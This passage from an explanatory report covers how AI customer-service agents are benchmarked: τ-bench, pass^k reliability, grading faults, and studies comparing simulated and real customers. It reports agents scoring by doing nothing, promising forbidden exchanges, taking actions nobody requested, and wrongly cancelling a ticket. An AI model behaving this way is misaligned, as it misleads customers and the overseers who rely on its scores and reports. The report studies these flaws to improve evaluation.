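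A large bank can afford all of this. But another bank with equally good data could reach the opposite conclusion by choosing more experienced operators or a stricter margin, and the milestone gives no reason to prefer either conclusion.

### A milestone that a computer could check

The 2023 survey added a much more ambitious task, which was to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". Respondents gave this an even chance within 27 years, or by about 2050, the latest date for any of the 39 tasks.

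In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of another prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

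How well people can predict a milestone is separate from how well they can verify it. Mathematical proofs are unusual because mathematicians can agree on what would count as success long before anyone achieves it, so a proof is no harder to recognise if the forecast for it was wrong by decades. Forecasters expected AI to handle phone banking within only a few years, and the dates they predicted have been arriving since 2022, but there is no way to tell whether they were right.

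Even the mathematics milestone has a part that Lean can't check. The wording rules out further human input, so on a strict reading, a proof that an AI system found with a mathematician's guidance wouldn't meet it. Lean could verify the proof, but people would still have to judge how much help the system had. Phone banking also has a part that is easy to check and a part that isn't. The bank's records show whether a replacement card was ordered, but there is no agreed way to measure the caller's annoyance.

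## τ-bench: grading a service agent by the records it leaves

τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for service agents, grades whole conversations by the state of the company's records afterwards. A language model plays the customer. The service agent talks to this simulated user and works on the database of an invented company. A program then compares the database with its goal state, meaning what it should contain if the agent handled the request correctly. The τ (tau) stands for tool, agent and user.

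Sierra, the company that released τ-bench in June 2024, builds and sells service agents, so it knows first-hand how they fail. It says in *τ³-Bench*, its announcement of the 2026 version, that this experience guided its choice of new tests. Sierra also has a commercial interest in the results, since low scores for general-purpose models suggest that businesses need a specialist to build on them. But it published the tasks and the grading code, and outsiders who checked them found many mistakes.

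Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) set the first version of *τ-bench* in two invented companies, a retailer and an airline, and kept both much simpler than real ones. The retailer has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 50 kinds of product. The airline has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

### One request from start to finish

Each task begins with a script that the service agent never sees. In one retail task, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She is supposed to mention both requests together. If the shop will do only one, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The script also describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

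The agent receives the shop's policy, which requires it to identify every customer by email address, or by name and zip code, even if the customer supplies a user ID. Before changing anything, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes. It may process only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei can have the return or the exchange but not both.

The agent also has 15 tools. Seven of them change the database, and the others look things up, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a human agent. The tools enforce some of the policy. The exchange tool, for instance, rejects an order that hasn't been delivered. The agent has to apply other rules itself. The airline's baggage allowance depends on the passenger's membership and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

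A successful run would go roughly like this:

1. Mei asks for the return and the exchange.
2. The agent asks for her name and zip code and finds her account.
3. It looks up the order and the available pet beds and chairs, then works out the price differences.
4. It explains that it can do only one of the two things, and that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
5. Mei chooses the return. The agent lists the details and she confirms them.
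6. The agent calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card.
7. The simulated user signals that the conversation is over.

The grading program then makes two checks. It compares the database with the goal state, which in this case differs from the starting database by a single return. It also searches the agent's messages for the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is the product of the two results:

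r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is either 0 or 1, so the agent gets no partial credit. It can look things up in any order and word its messages in any way, but it scores zero if it refunds the wrong card, processes the exchange instead, or tells Mei only one of the two amounts.

Unlike Walker and colleagues' formula, τ-bench builds the policy into the goal state and leaves out user satisfaction. The score is the same even if Mei ends the conversation as sad as she began it.

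This kind of grading works only if each script has exactly one correct outcome. If Mei's script didn't specify how she wanted her refund, the simulated user might ask for a gift card in one run and a credit card in the next, and only one would match the goal state. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every retail task more than 40 times with an agent based on GPT-4-Turbo, checked the tasks it rarely or never passed, and rewrote ambiguous scripts.

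The best model tested in the 2024 τ-bench paper was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks. The paper reviewed 40 of GPT-4o's retail failures and blamed four on faulty scripts. In about 55% of the other 36, the agent entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25% it made the wrong decision under the policy, and in 19% it completed only part of the request.

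The τ-bench paper also tests GPT-4o without the policy in its instructions. Its retail score fell by only 4.4 percentage points, to 56.8%, while its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The retail rules are close to common sense, so an agent that has never read them will usually do the right thing. A good retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows its policy. The airline tasks are much better evidence, because common sense can't tell an agent that a silver member in economy gets two free bags.

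### The same request, again and again

A shop's customers keep making the same few requests, and an agent that handles one correctly may get it wrong the next time. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to different AI models, gives an example on its *τ²-Bench* leaderboard. A customer asks to cancel a basic economy ticket that the policy says can't be cancelled. In one run, the small model GPT-4o mini cited the rule and refused. In another, it looked up the same reservation, cancelled it and promised a $208 refund.

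To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. The attempts differ because the simulated user words its messages a little differently each time. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, then

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices in which every run succeeded.

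Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times and succeeds six times. Its success rate on a single try is 6/8, or 75%. There are C(8,4) = 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and C(6,4) = 15 of them contain only successes. The estimate for four successes in a row is therefore 15/70, or 21%.

Simply raising 75% to the fourth power, which gives 32%, is a biased method because 75% is an estimate from eight runs, not the agent's true success rate. A lucky set of runs raises the fourth power more than an unlucky set lowers it, so the results are too high on average. For an agent whose true rate is 75%, this method would average 39%, while the formula with combinations would average the correct 32%.

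An older measure with a similar name, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In the example it is 100%, because the agent failed only twice, so any four runs must include a success. This measure suits computer code, where a programmer can run automatic checks on several attempts and keep one that works. But a customer whose ticket the agent has wrongly cancelled isn't helped by three other conversations in which it would have refused. The same eight runs give 21% on one measure and 100% on the other, so it matters which one a company quotes.

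The 2024 leaderboard in Sierra's *τ-bench*, the benchmark's code repository, shows how quickly scores fell as k increased:

| Model and domain | k=1 | k=2 | k=3 | k=4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, airline | 42% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), airline | 46% | 33% | 26% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, retail | 60% | 49% | 43% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), retail | 69% | 58% | 51% | 46% |

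These figures are historical, but the decline is still informative. If GPT-4o had had the same 42% chance on every airline task, it would have passed four times in a row only 3% of the time. If it had always passed 42% of the tasks and always failed the rest, its score would have stayed at 42%. The real figure of 20% lies between the two, so GPT-4o handled some tasks reliably and others by luck. A company that knew which requests were unreliable could send them to human agents. It couldn't tell from the average success rate alone whether GPT-4o handled any requests reliably.

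GPT-4o's 42% on the airline tasks is also seven points higher than its 35% in the original paper. There are only 50 of these tasks, so each is worth two points, and a gap of a few points between two models may mean very little.

### Customers who act and policies that the agent must find

In the original benchmark, only the agent can change anything, but in real technical support the customer controls much of the equipment. Barres and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with τ²-bench, which adds a telecom company whose customers need help with faults and gives the simulated user tools too. If a phone has no data connection, for instance, the agent can check the account, but only the customer can check or change the phone's settings. The agent has to give instructions, learn what happened and decide what to try next.

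When Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks with the agent controlling everything itself, success rates were 18 to 25 percentage points higher than when the agent had to work through the customer. The faults are the same in both conditions, so the difference measures how much having to coordinate with the customer lowers success. Conversational skill affects the outcome directly here, because an agent that gives unclear instructions leaves the phone broken, however human it sounds.

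τ³-bench followed in March 2026 with a set of banking tasks and a version for speech, τ-Voice. In the retail and airline domains, the whole policy fits in the agent's instructions. The bank instead has 698 documents about 21 categories of product, including internal procedures for disputed payments, lost cards and customers who want to leave. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a task draws on 18.6 of these documents and takes 9.5 tool calls on average. The agent isn't even given a full list of its tools. Some appear only in the documents, so it can't use them until it has found the right page.

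In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The agent has to find both policies and notice that they interact, because handling the requests in the wrong order spoils the result. The agent must also reject a later claim by the customer that contradicts the policy.

When the banking tasks came out, the best model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which succeeded on 25.5% of them on a single try and on 9.3% four times in a row. Searching for documents was only part of the difficulty, since the best score was still only about 40% when Sierra gave models the documents they needed. GPT-5.5 later raised the single-try score by about half, to 37.4%, and more than doubled the four-in-a-row score, which measures reliability, to 20.6%. It also made fewer than half as many searches per task as GPT-5.2.

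Sierra describes two habits that separate weaker agents from stronger ones. Weaker agents search once at the start and don't search again when the customer brings up something new. Many agents also do everything the customer needs and then add something nobody asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute while replacing a card. Grading against the goal state catches the extra dispute, which a person reading the transcript might mistake for thoroughness.

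### Scores in late 2026

Recent scores come from several organisations that run the tasks under different conditions or collect results from elsewhere. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* and AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* are public rankings of model scores. OpenRouter runs the airline tasks itself. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently of their developers, reports its results in *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

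| Domain | Best score | Model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 99.3% | Claude Opus 4.6 | LLM Stats |
| Retail | 91.9% | Claude Opus 4.6 | AnotherWrapper, August 2026 |
| Airline | 80.0% | GPT-5.1 | OpenRouter, November 2026 |
| Banking | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max | Artificial Analysis, December 2026 |

On a single try, the leading models have essentially solved the telecom tasks and nearly solved the retail tasks, but they still fail about half of the banking tasks, even though the best banking score has doubled since March. xAI's Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%) scored below Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max on banking, and the gap between the two is too small to rank them.

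The strongest public models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, aren't among the three leaders, but Artificial Analysis may never have run the banking tasks on them. It dropped those tasks from its main index in September, and both models came out in November. Both are well ahead of older models on most other work, so AI can probably now do better than 51% on these tasks.

The banking score is modest evidence against the view that a leading lab could meet the phone-banking milestone within a year. The tests use general-purpose models that first read the bank's documents during a conversation. A lab building a system for a particular bank could train it on those documents and test it for months. The milestone also requires only parity with human operators, and a new employee working from 698 documents while a customer waited would get some of these requests wrong too.

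The airline result is harder to interpret. GPT-5.1 was about a year old when it topped OpenRouter's list, and 63 of the 141 entries scored between 72.7% and 80.0%. Something these different models have in common is probably limiting their scores to just below the same level. They all face the same tasks, grading program and simulated user, which is played by Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenRouter warns that this simulated user sometimes ends the conversation too early or reveals its hidden script, and that replacing it changes the scores. Sierra reports that leading models routinely exceed 80% on the airline tasks under its own test conditions.

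### Faults in the grading

Some airline tasks ask for something that the policy forbids. The agent should refuse, so the goal state is the same as the starting database, and often there are no figures for it to mention. An agent that does nothing then passes. Researchers auditing agent benchmarks in 2025 ran a do-nothing agent on the original airline tasks, and it scored 38%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o in the original paper.

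GPT-4o compares even less favorably with an agent that does nothing as k increases. The inactive agent behaves the same way every time, so it would still score 38% at k=4, nearly twice GPT-4o's 20%. Some of the tasks that GPT-4o seemed to handle reliably may also have been ones where doing nothing was enough. pass^k measures consistency, but it can't distinguish competence from inactivity unless the underlying grading does.

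An agent that talks to the customer can also benefit from this fault. The shop's agent in the boots example, which never changed the order record, would get full marks on a τ-bench task with no required figures. The benchmark catches an agent that makes a forbidden exchange, but not one that only promises it. OpenRouter's version of the airline tasks includes written expectations, such as that the agent should refuse the cancellation, but the grading program doesn't use them.

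Checking the agent's messages for exact figures can also reject correct answers, though this is a smaller problem. In one airline task, a customer moves five business-class reservations to economy and asks how much this saves. The program looks for 23553, so it fails an agent that gives the unrounded amount of $23,552.50. It also fails an agent that made all five changes correctly but told the customer the saving was $14,965. The second failure seems fair, since a customer might make plans based on that figure.

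Another fault came from an agent setup on Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard that showed the model sample conversations before each task. The samples contained tasks from the test itself. The team removed the setup's results on 8 December 2025, according to the changelog of *TAU-bench Airline*. The best remaining score was 56%.

Since the tasks are public, models may also have seen them in training. OpenRouter argues that this matters less than in a quiz, because the agent still has to carry out each step correctly against a live database. That is partly right, but much of the difficulty in Mei's task is working out that the return saves more than the exchange, and a model that had memorised the expected action could skip that.

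The most interesting fault in the benchmark involved Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A customer wanted to change the flights on a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy prohibits this, so the benchmark treated refusal as the correct response. But the policy also allows any reservation, including basic economy, to move to a different cabin, and it allows flight changes in the other cabins. Claude therefore offered to upgrade the cabin first and then change the flights. Every step followed the written rules, but the final database didn't match the goal state, so the program marked the attempt as a failure.

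A real airline might be glad to sell the upgrade, or it might regard it as a loophole that undermines its cheapest fare. The policy doesn't settle the question. But Yao and colleagues had already accepted a similar way around the same rule. In their paper's opening example, a customer also wants to change a basic economy flight, and the right answer is to offer to cancel the ticket, which is allowed within 24 hours of booking, and book a new one. The task's author hadn't thought of the upgrade, but it is hard to see why a careful agent should find one workaround and refuse the other.

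The τ³-bench release included more than 75 task fixes, which corrected wrong expected actions, removed ambiguities and tightened the grading. An Amazon project called τ²-Bench Verified prompted many of them, and Anthropic contributed several. Companies have an interest in how a benchmark scores their own models, so it helps that the changes are public.

The faults don't cancel out, because they affect different agents most. Rewarding inaction raises scores, especially for weak agents and those that rarely act. Wrong expected actions lower scores and matter most for the best agents, since a few bad tasks can account for most of their remaining failures. If three of the 50 airline tasks had impossible goal states, a perfect agent would score 94%. Scores from before and after the repairs are therefore not comparable, and part of any apparent progress between 2024 and 2026 comes from corrected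 grading.

### What the final database misses

Even with a faultless goal state, the test checks only the final state of the database. Yao and colleagues acknowledged from the start that an agent could process a return without asking for confirmation and still pass. It could also pass after a more serious breach. Suppose the agent skips the identity check and returns Mei's water bottle for anyone who gives her order number. The refund goes to her own credit card and the database matches the goal state, so the agent gets full marks, even though a security team would want to investigate the conversation. The test also wouldn't detect an agent looking up another customer's address, because reading a record doesn't change it.

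CRM-Agent-Bench, one of several successors from 2026, addresses this by checking for forbidden intermediate steps as well as grading the final result. This requires a record of every tool call and a list of things the agent must never do, which takes more work than writing down one correct outcome. This approach also avoids part of the Claude Opus 4.5 problem, because the agent can still take a route that the task's author didn't foresee, as long as it breaks no rule.

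AutomationBench-AA, which replaced the banking tasks in Artificial Analysis' index, works in a similar way, although its 657 tasks are office workflows rather than customer conversations. An agent earns partial credit for each objective it completes, but scores zero on a task if it violates any guardrail, meaning a limit on what it may do. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5%, but it completed every objective without a violation in only 41.6% of the workflows, compared with 32.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores suggests that it usually gets most of a job done, which is useful if a person checks and finishes the work, but a customer who asks for three changes to a booking will want all three.

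Ambiguous policies are harder to test this way. τ-bench deliberately removed ambiguity by repeatedly revising each script until it had one correct outcome, because grading requires a goal state to compare with. Yet even its simplified airline policy leaves room for judgement. If a gold member complains about a cancelled flight and asks for compensation, the agent "can offer a certificate as a gesture". One human agent might offer it immediately and another might first see whether an apology was enough, and both would be following the policy.

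DRIP-R, another 2026 benchmark, deliberately uses policies that can be read in more than one way. This makes it more realistic but harder to grade than a simple database comparison, since someone has to decide which readings are reasonable and what the agent should do about them. In many cases the best response is probably to escalate, but τ-bench allows a transfer to a human agent only when the request is beyond what the agent can do, and the agent gets no credit for recognising that the rules are unclear.

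Thinkingbox, also from 2026, focuses on repeated success, which matters more as average scores approach 100%. Even at 99.3%, the best telecom score, a company with 10,000 such requests a day would mishandle about 70 of them, assuming its customers behave like the simulated ones, which they may not.

Showing that an agent is much more reliable than this takes many runs. An agent that succeeds n times in a row could still have a failure rate as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 requests would therefore take around 3,000 successes in a row. Running all 115 retail tasks eight times each gives 920 attempts at only 115 different requests.

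## Real people in place of simulated customers

A benchmark like τ-bench can run hundreds of conversations overnight because a language model plays the customer. Its scores predict how an agent will do at a real company only if the agent has roughly the same successes and failures with simulated customers as with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having people play the customer using τ-bench's scripts.

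They used GPT-4o as the service agent in every conversation and graded each one in the usual way, by checking the final database and whether the agent had mentioned the required figures. To choose tasks, they ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer. They grouped the tasks into six levels of difficulty by the number of successful runs, from zero to five, and took three from each level. In one task that GPT-4o completed in all five runs, the customer wants to switch to the cheapest desk lamp and have the difference put on a gift card. In one that it never completed, the customer wants to exchange a 500 ml water bottle for a 1,000 ml one, in another material if necessary. It isn't obvious why the second task is harder.

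The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Eight of the nine groups had about 40 people each, and the other had 22. Each person handled four of the 18 tasks in a chat window, two from the harder levels and two from the easier ones. The instructions were to get every request done and invent nothing, but otherwise to talk as they normally would. Seshadri and colleagues had removed names and personality traits from the scripts so that people wouldn't act a part.

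### The size of the gap

The agent's score also depended on which model simulated the customer. Over all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That difference of almost nine points is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

With the US participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations. With simulated users it had succeeded in 50% on the same 18 tasks, so the two averages look close. But an average can come out right because errors in opposite directions cancel. Seshadri and colleagues therefore adapted a measure called expected calibration error, which compares the two success rates at each level of difficulty:

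ECE = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the people's conversations at that level. The result is the average gap between the two rates, regardless of which is higher.

Suppose people hold 60 conversations on easy tasks and 40 on hard ones. With simulated users, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on the easy tasks and 20% on the hard ones. With people, it succeeds 60% of the time on the easy tasks and 50% on the hard ones. The gaps are 20 and 30 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24 points. Yet the overall success rate is 56% with both simulated users and people, so comparing only the totals would show no error.

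For the US participants, the calibration error was 15.1 points. The largest gaps were on the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, and on moderate tasks, where its success rate fell from 60% with simulated users to 39.0% with people.

The overstatement is the more convincing of these two results. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Some of the tasks at the 0% level were therefore probably there through bad luck, and the agent would have done better on them in a second round with the same simulated users. Luck is a poor explanation for the gap at the 60% level. GPT-4o averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks, so a second round would be more likely to raise the simulated score at that level than to lower it to 39%. Still, each level rests on only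 three scripts, so one odd script could account for much of the gap at either level.

### Which customers the agent served well

The US average hid a large difference between two groups. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The simulated customer was also a less accurate stand-in for the second group, with a calibration error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the first.

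After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, a statistical model still put the odds of success about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English. The gap widened with age, from 8 points among people aged 18–34 to 19 points among those aged 55 and over, though the older group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The study can't separate dialect from race, because Seshadri and colleagues recruited only White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and only Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). It also doesn't show exactly where the conversations went wrong, but the types of error offer a clue. The agent took the right action with a wrong detail, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with SAE speakers. Young participants in India, Kenya and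 Nigeria had success rates between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

A company that tested its agent on one simulated customer would get a single number and have no reason to suspect any of this. Comparing the calibration errors of small groups is less reliable, however, because forty people produce only about 27 conversations at each level of difficulty. With so few, even a perfect simulation would show a calibration error of about five points by chance.

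### How simulated customers talk

Conversations with simulated and real customers were about equally long, with a similar number of words in each message. But simulated customers included a polite phrase, such as "please" or "thank you", in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for real customers. Simulated customers also asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for real customers.

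The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and judged who was at fault. The agent alone was to blame in 49% of the simulated failures and the customer in 40%, compared with 24% and 62% when the customers were people. People misunderstood things, left things out or only partly followed the script. A developer who studied only simulated failures would therefore spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping it cope with confused customers.

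This also makes the 45.2% harder to interpret. The goal state assumes that the customer asks for everything in the script. If a participant forgets the second of two exchanges, the agent fails the task even if it did exactly what it was asked. A customer who really needed the exchange would be unlikely to forget it. But real customers do misread order numbers and leave out details, and a good agent should catch some of these mistakes. The grading program can't distinguish between these cases, so the success rate with paid participants is only a rough estimate of the rate with real customers.

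Paid participants are also unlikely to give up halfway through. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated user can't decline the goal in its script, because its willingness is fixed from the start. The same is largely true of people told to complete every request. Replacing simulated users with role-players can therefore make the tone of the conversation more realistic, but the customers will probably still be too patient.

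### Results with a newer agent

Seshadri and colleagues had a good reason to choose GPT-4o. It came out in May 2024, before τ-bench, so the tasks couldn't have been in its training data. But it is far behind the agents of late 2026. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. They had 451 people in the United States work through all 165 retail and airline tasks, and ran 31 simulated users on the same tasks.

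GPT-5.2 succeeded with people 63.6% of the time. Most of the general-purpose models made easier customers than that, and with the easiest of them the agent reached 77.8%. The tendency of simulation to flatter the agent on average therefore survives with a stronger agent, and the gap of 14 points in the worst case is larger than the 5 points in the GPT-4o study. (The two human success rates aren't comparable, because Seshadri and colleagues deliberately spread their tasks evenly over the levels of difficulty and Zhou and colleagues discarded conversations in which a participant had played the role badly.)

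The differences in manner also remain, and they suggest why people are harder to serve. In a task about returning an air purifier, one participant answered a request for a name and zip code with "Daiki Johnson 80273". The conversation took eight turns because the agent had to ask for every further detail. A simulated user on the same task wrote full sentences, volunteered that it didn't know the order number, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. A conversation in which the customer provides everything the agent needs in the first two messages doesn't test whether the agent can ask for missing information.

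The choice of simulated user may affect scores less in some settings. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent works across several apps and consults its user, reports that scores for an agent based on GPT-5.5 had a standard deviation of only about two points across simulated users. Even so, the agent completed 39.2% of individual tasks with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5% with GPT-5.

The dialect gap most needs replicating. About 89% of the participants in the GPT-5.2 study gave English as their primary language, and Zhou and colleagues didn't compare dialects. A newer model might well understand more ways of writing English, but the evidence so far doesn't show whether the gap has closed.

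Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had completed their task. In 71% of the conversations the grading program marked as failures, the participant thought the agent had succeeded. In 33% of those it marked as successes, the participant thought the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the program misses much of what people care about, and it does miss qualities such as efficiency. But the disagreement doesn't show that the program was wrong about whether the agent completed the task, since customers can be pleased with a false promise and annoyed by a correct refusal, as in the boots example.

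### Bus callers in Pittsburgh

Researchers faced the same problem long before language models played customers. In the Spoken Dialog Challenge of 2010, teams built telephone systems to give out bus times in Pittsburgh. The organisers first tested them with callers who were mostly spoken-dialogue researchers from around the world. These callers received their travel plans as pictures so that written instructions wouldn't influence how they phrased their requests. The three most stable systems then answered the public's evening and early-morning calls to the local transport authority.

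In *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, Black, Burger and colleagues counted a call as successful if the system gave a correct bus time or correctly reported that there was no suitable bus. They were fairly generous, accepting a stop within 15 minutes' walk. They didn't reveal which team built which system.

| System | Success with researchers | Success with the public | Words misrecognised, researchers | Words misrecognised, public |
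|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 27.5% | 35.7% |

All three systems did worse with the public, but the change in their order is more troubling. System 3 was easily the best in the test but lost 25 points with the public, while System 4 lost fewer than three and came out ahead. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since the two systems differed by about 2.5 standard errors in each test, in opposite directions.

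Speech recognition explains much of the drop. The two systems had misheard the researchers about equally often, but System 3 misheard the public far more. Black and colleagues suggest that System 4 benefited from asking for one piece of information at a time, which kept callers' answers short and predictable. The researchers may have spoken in a way that suited the machine however it phrased its questions. System 4's calls were also the longest of the three, at about two minutes each, so a designer with only the laboratory results could easily have mistaken its step-by-step questions for a defect.

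Some of the public's calls may have been wrongly counted as failures, because a caller who hung up when the bus arrived counted against the system. Such calls affect the absolute success rates more than the ranking, unless one system's callers were more likely than another's to see their bus arrive.

The GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 studies don't show whether τ-bench ranks agents correctly, because people in each study talked to only one agent. Inflated scores don't affect the ranking if the inflation is about the same for every agent. But the order could reverse with real customers, as it did in Pittsburgh, especially if one agent relies on customers to volunteer everything.

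Finding out would be expensive but feasible. If one agent's true success rate with people were 64% and another's were 70%, a researcher would need about 960 conversations with each agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take 240 people per agent if each person did four tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend a cheaper compromise, in which researchers use simulated users to compare agents broadly, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and report whether the ranking held.

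### Making simulated customers more human

Attempts to fix the simulated user by telling it to behave more like a person have had discouraging results so far. Seshadri and colleagues limited it to one or two polite phrases per conversation. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Eleven of the 18 tasks also moved to a different level of difficulty. They take this as evidence that the prompt matters, but it is weak evidence because a task that succeeds half the time would land on a different level in about three out of four repeats even with the same prompt.

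Zhou and colleagues went further and wrote a persona that revealed information gradually, pushed back and got annoyed at errors. On 50 tasks, this made the simulated user less polite, as intended, but also more hesitant than real people. Its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found a similar pattern when they compared several methods against the conversations from the GPT-5.2 study. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer without a persona, the agent's success rate differed by 21 points from its rate with people. One method of generating realistic personas made this customer much harder to tell from a human but increased the difference to 34 points. Their own method, which learns personas from recorded conversations, reduced it to 12 points. The method had almost no effect with GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer, and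 with the small model Llama 3.1 8B it moved the simulated results further from the human ones.

Sounding human is not the same as doing the job, as with GPT-4.5's persona prompt in the Turing test. A simulated user can sound like a person and still not cause the difficulties a person would, or cause others instead. In the GPT-5.2 study, GPT-4o imitated people's style poorly but came closest to them in calibration error, at 9.6 points. Separate batches of people differed by 8.1 points on the same measure, so GPT-4o had little room to improve on it.

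Training a model to play users is more promising than instructing a general-purpose one. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that conversations by GPT-5.6 Sol passed a test of naturalness 10.2% of the time, compared with 71.8% for UserLM-2.0, a model trained for the role, which was also better than any other simulator at covering what the user was supposed to convey.

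Some evidence suggests that this carries over to real people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports on assistants trained by practising on simulated users. People preferred an assistant that had practised on a role-playing language model to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred one that had practised on a model trained on real users' messages to the untrained version 58.1% of the time. These were general assistants rather than service agents, but companies that train agents on simulated customers face the same risk that the agent will improve only with simulated customers.

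### Difficult customers and better scripts

Researchers can also test the agent with several kinds of difficult customers instead of one typical customer. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 recent language models in six domains, including customer service. The customer service part has 132 cases with written policies. They ran each case with a neutral customer and with eight others, including one who gives up early, one who doubts their own memory and one who wants the reason for every outcome.

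In a pilot with one model, the customer's behaviour changed the outcome only when the policy let the agent offer to pass the case to a manager. If the rules leave the agent no choice, persistent and meek customers get the same answer. Deng and colleagues therefore kept the versions of cases that had this option, along with the customers who had affected the outcome. This makes the benchmark more sensitive, but the effects it shows are larger than a company should expect across all its enquiries.

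The full results support the pilot's explanation. Customers who wanted reasons and customers who gave up early each lowered the share of correctly completed cases by about seven percentage points, on average across 14 models. The agents decided almost as accurately as before, but more conversations ended wrongly.

When a refusal had to go to a manager, the customers who gave up early said "never mind" before the agent could take a callback number and send the case on. Completion on these cases fell from 72% to 48%. After the agent had approved and carried out a request, the customers who wanted reasons asked why the problem had happened, and the agent often couldn't explain and offered a manager instead. It passed 31% of approved cases to a manager, compared with 4% for the neutral customer, although the policy required it to close them.

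Even a strong model like GPT-6 Astra completed 95% of cases with the self-doubting customer but 72% with the one who wanted reasons. This is good evidence that an agent's score still depends heavily on the customer in late 2026. However, GPT-6 Luna simulated all the customers, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether simulated customers follow their personas doesn't establish that they behave like people. Nobody knows how many real customers resemble each of the eight personas, so a company can use the results to find weaknesses but not to predict its overall success rate.

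Even a perfectly realistic customer would be of limited use with a poor script. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) had language models rate the scripts. The ratings cover whether the expected behaviour fits the customer's request and the policy, how many rules the customer's requests would break, and what share of the rules at least three tasks challenge with such requests. The ratings fell when the researchers deliberately mixed up tasks and policies, and agreed moderately well with one human annotator's ratings of 50 tasks.

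On the 50 airline tasks of τ³-bench, the average task challenged about half a rule, compared with about two in the most demanding sets of tasks generated by language models. One model rated only 31% of the policy's rules as meeting the three-task standard, and another rated 46%. The repaired benchmark also received low marks for consistency, but this was partly unfair because τ³-bench usually specifies only the final outcome, and the raters took off marks for every step that the task's author hadn't written down. The two models also disagreed about whether its expected behaviour fitted the customers' requests or the policy better. Their judgements are more useful for finding tasks that a person should reread than for grading a benchmark, and they don't cover the simulated user who will perform the script.

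## τ-Voice: the same requests made by telephone

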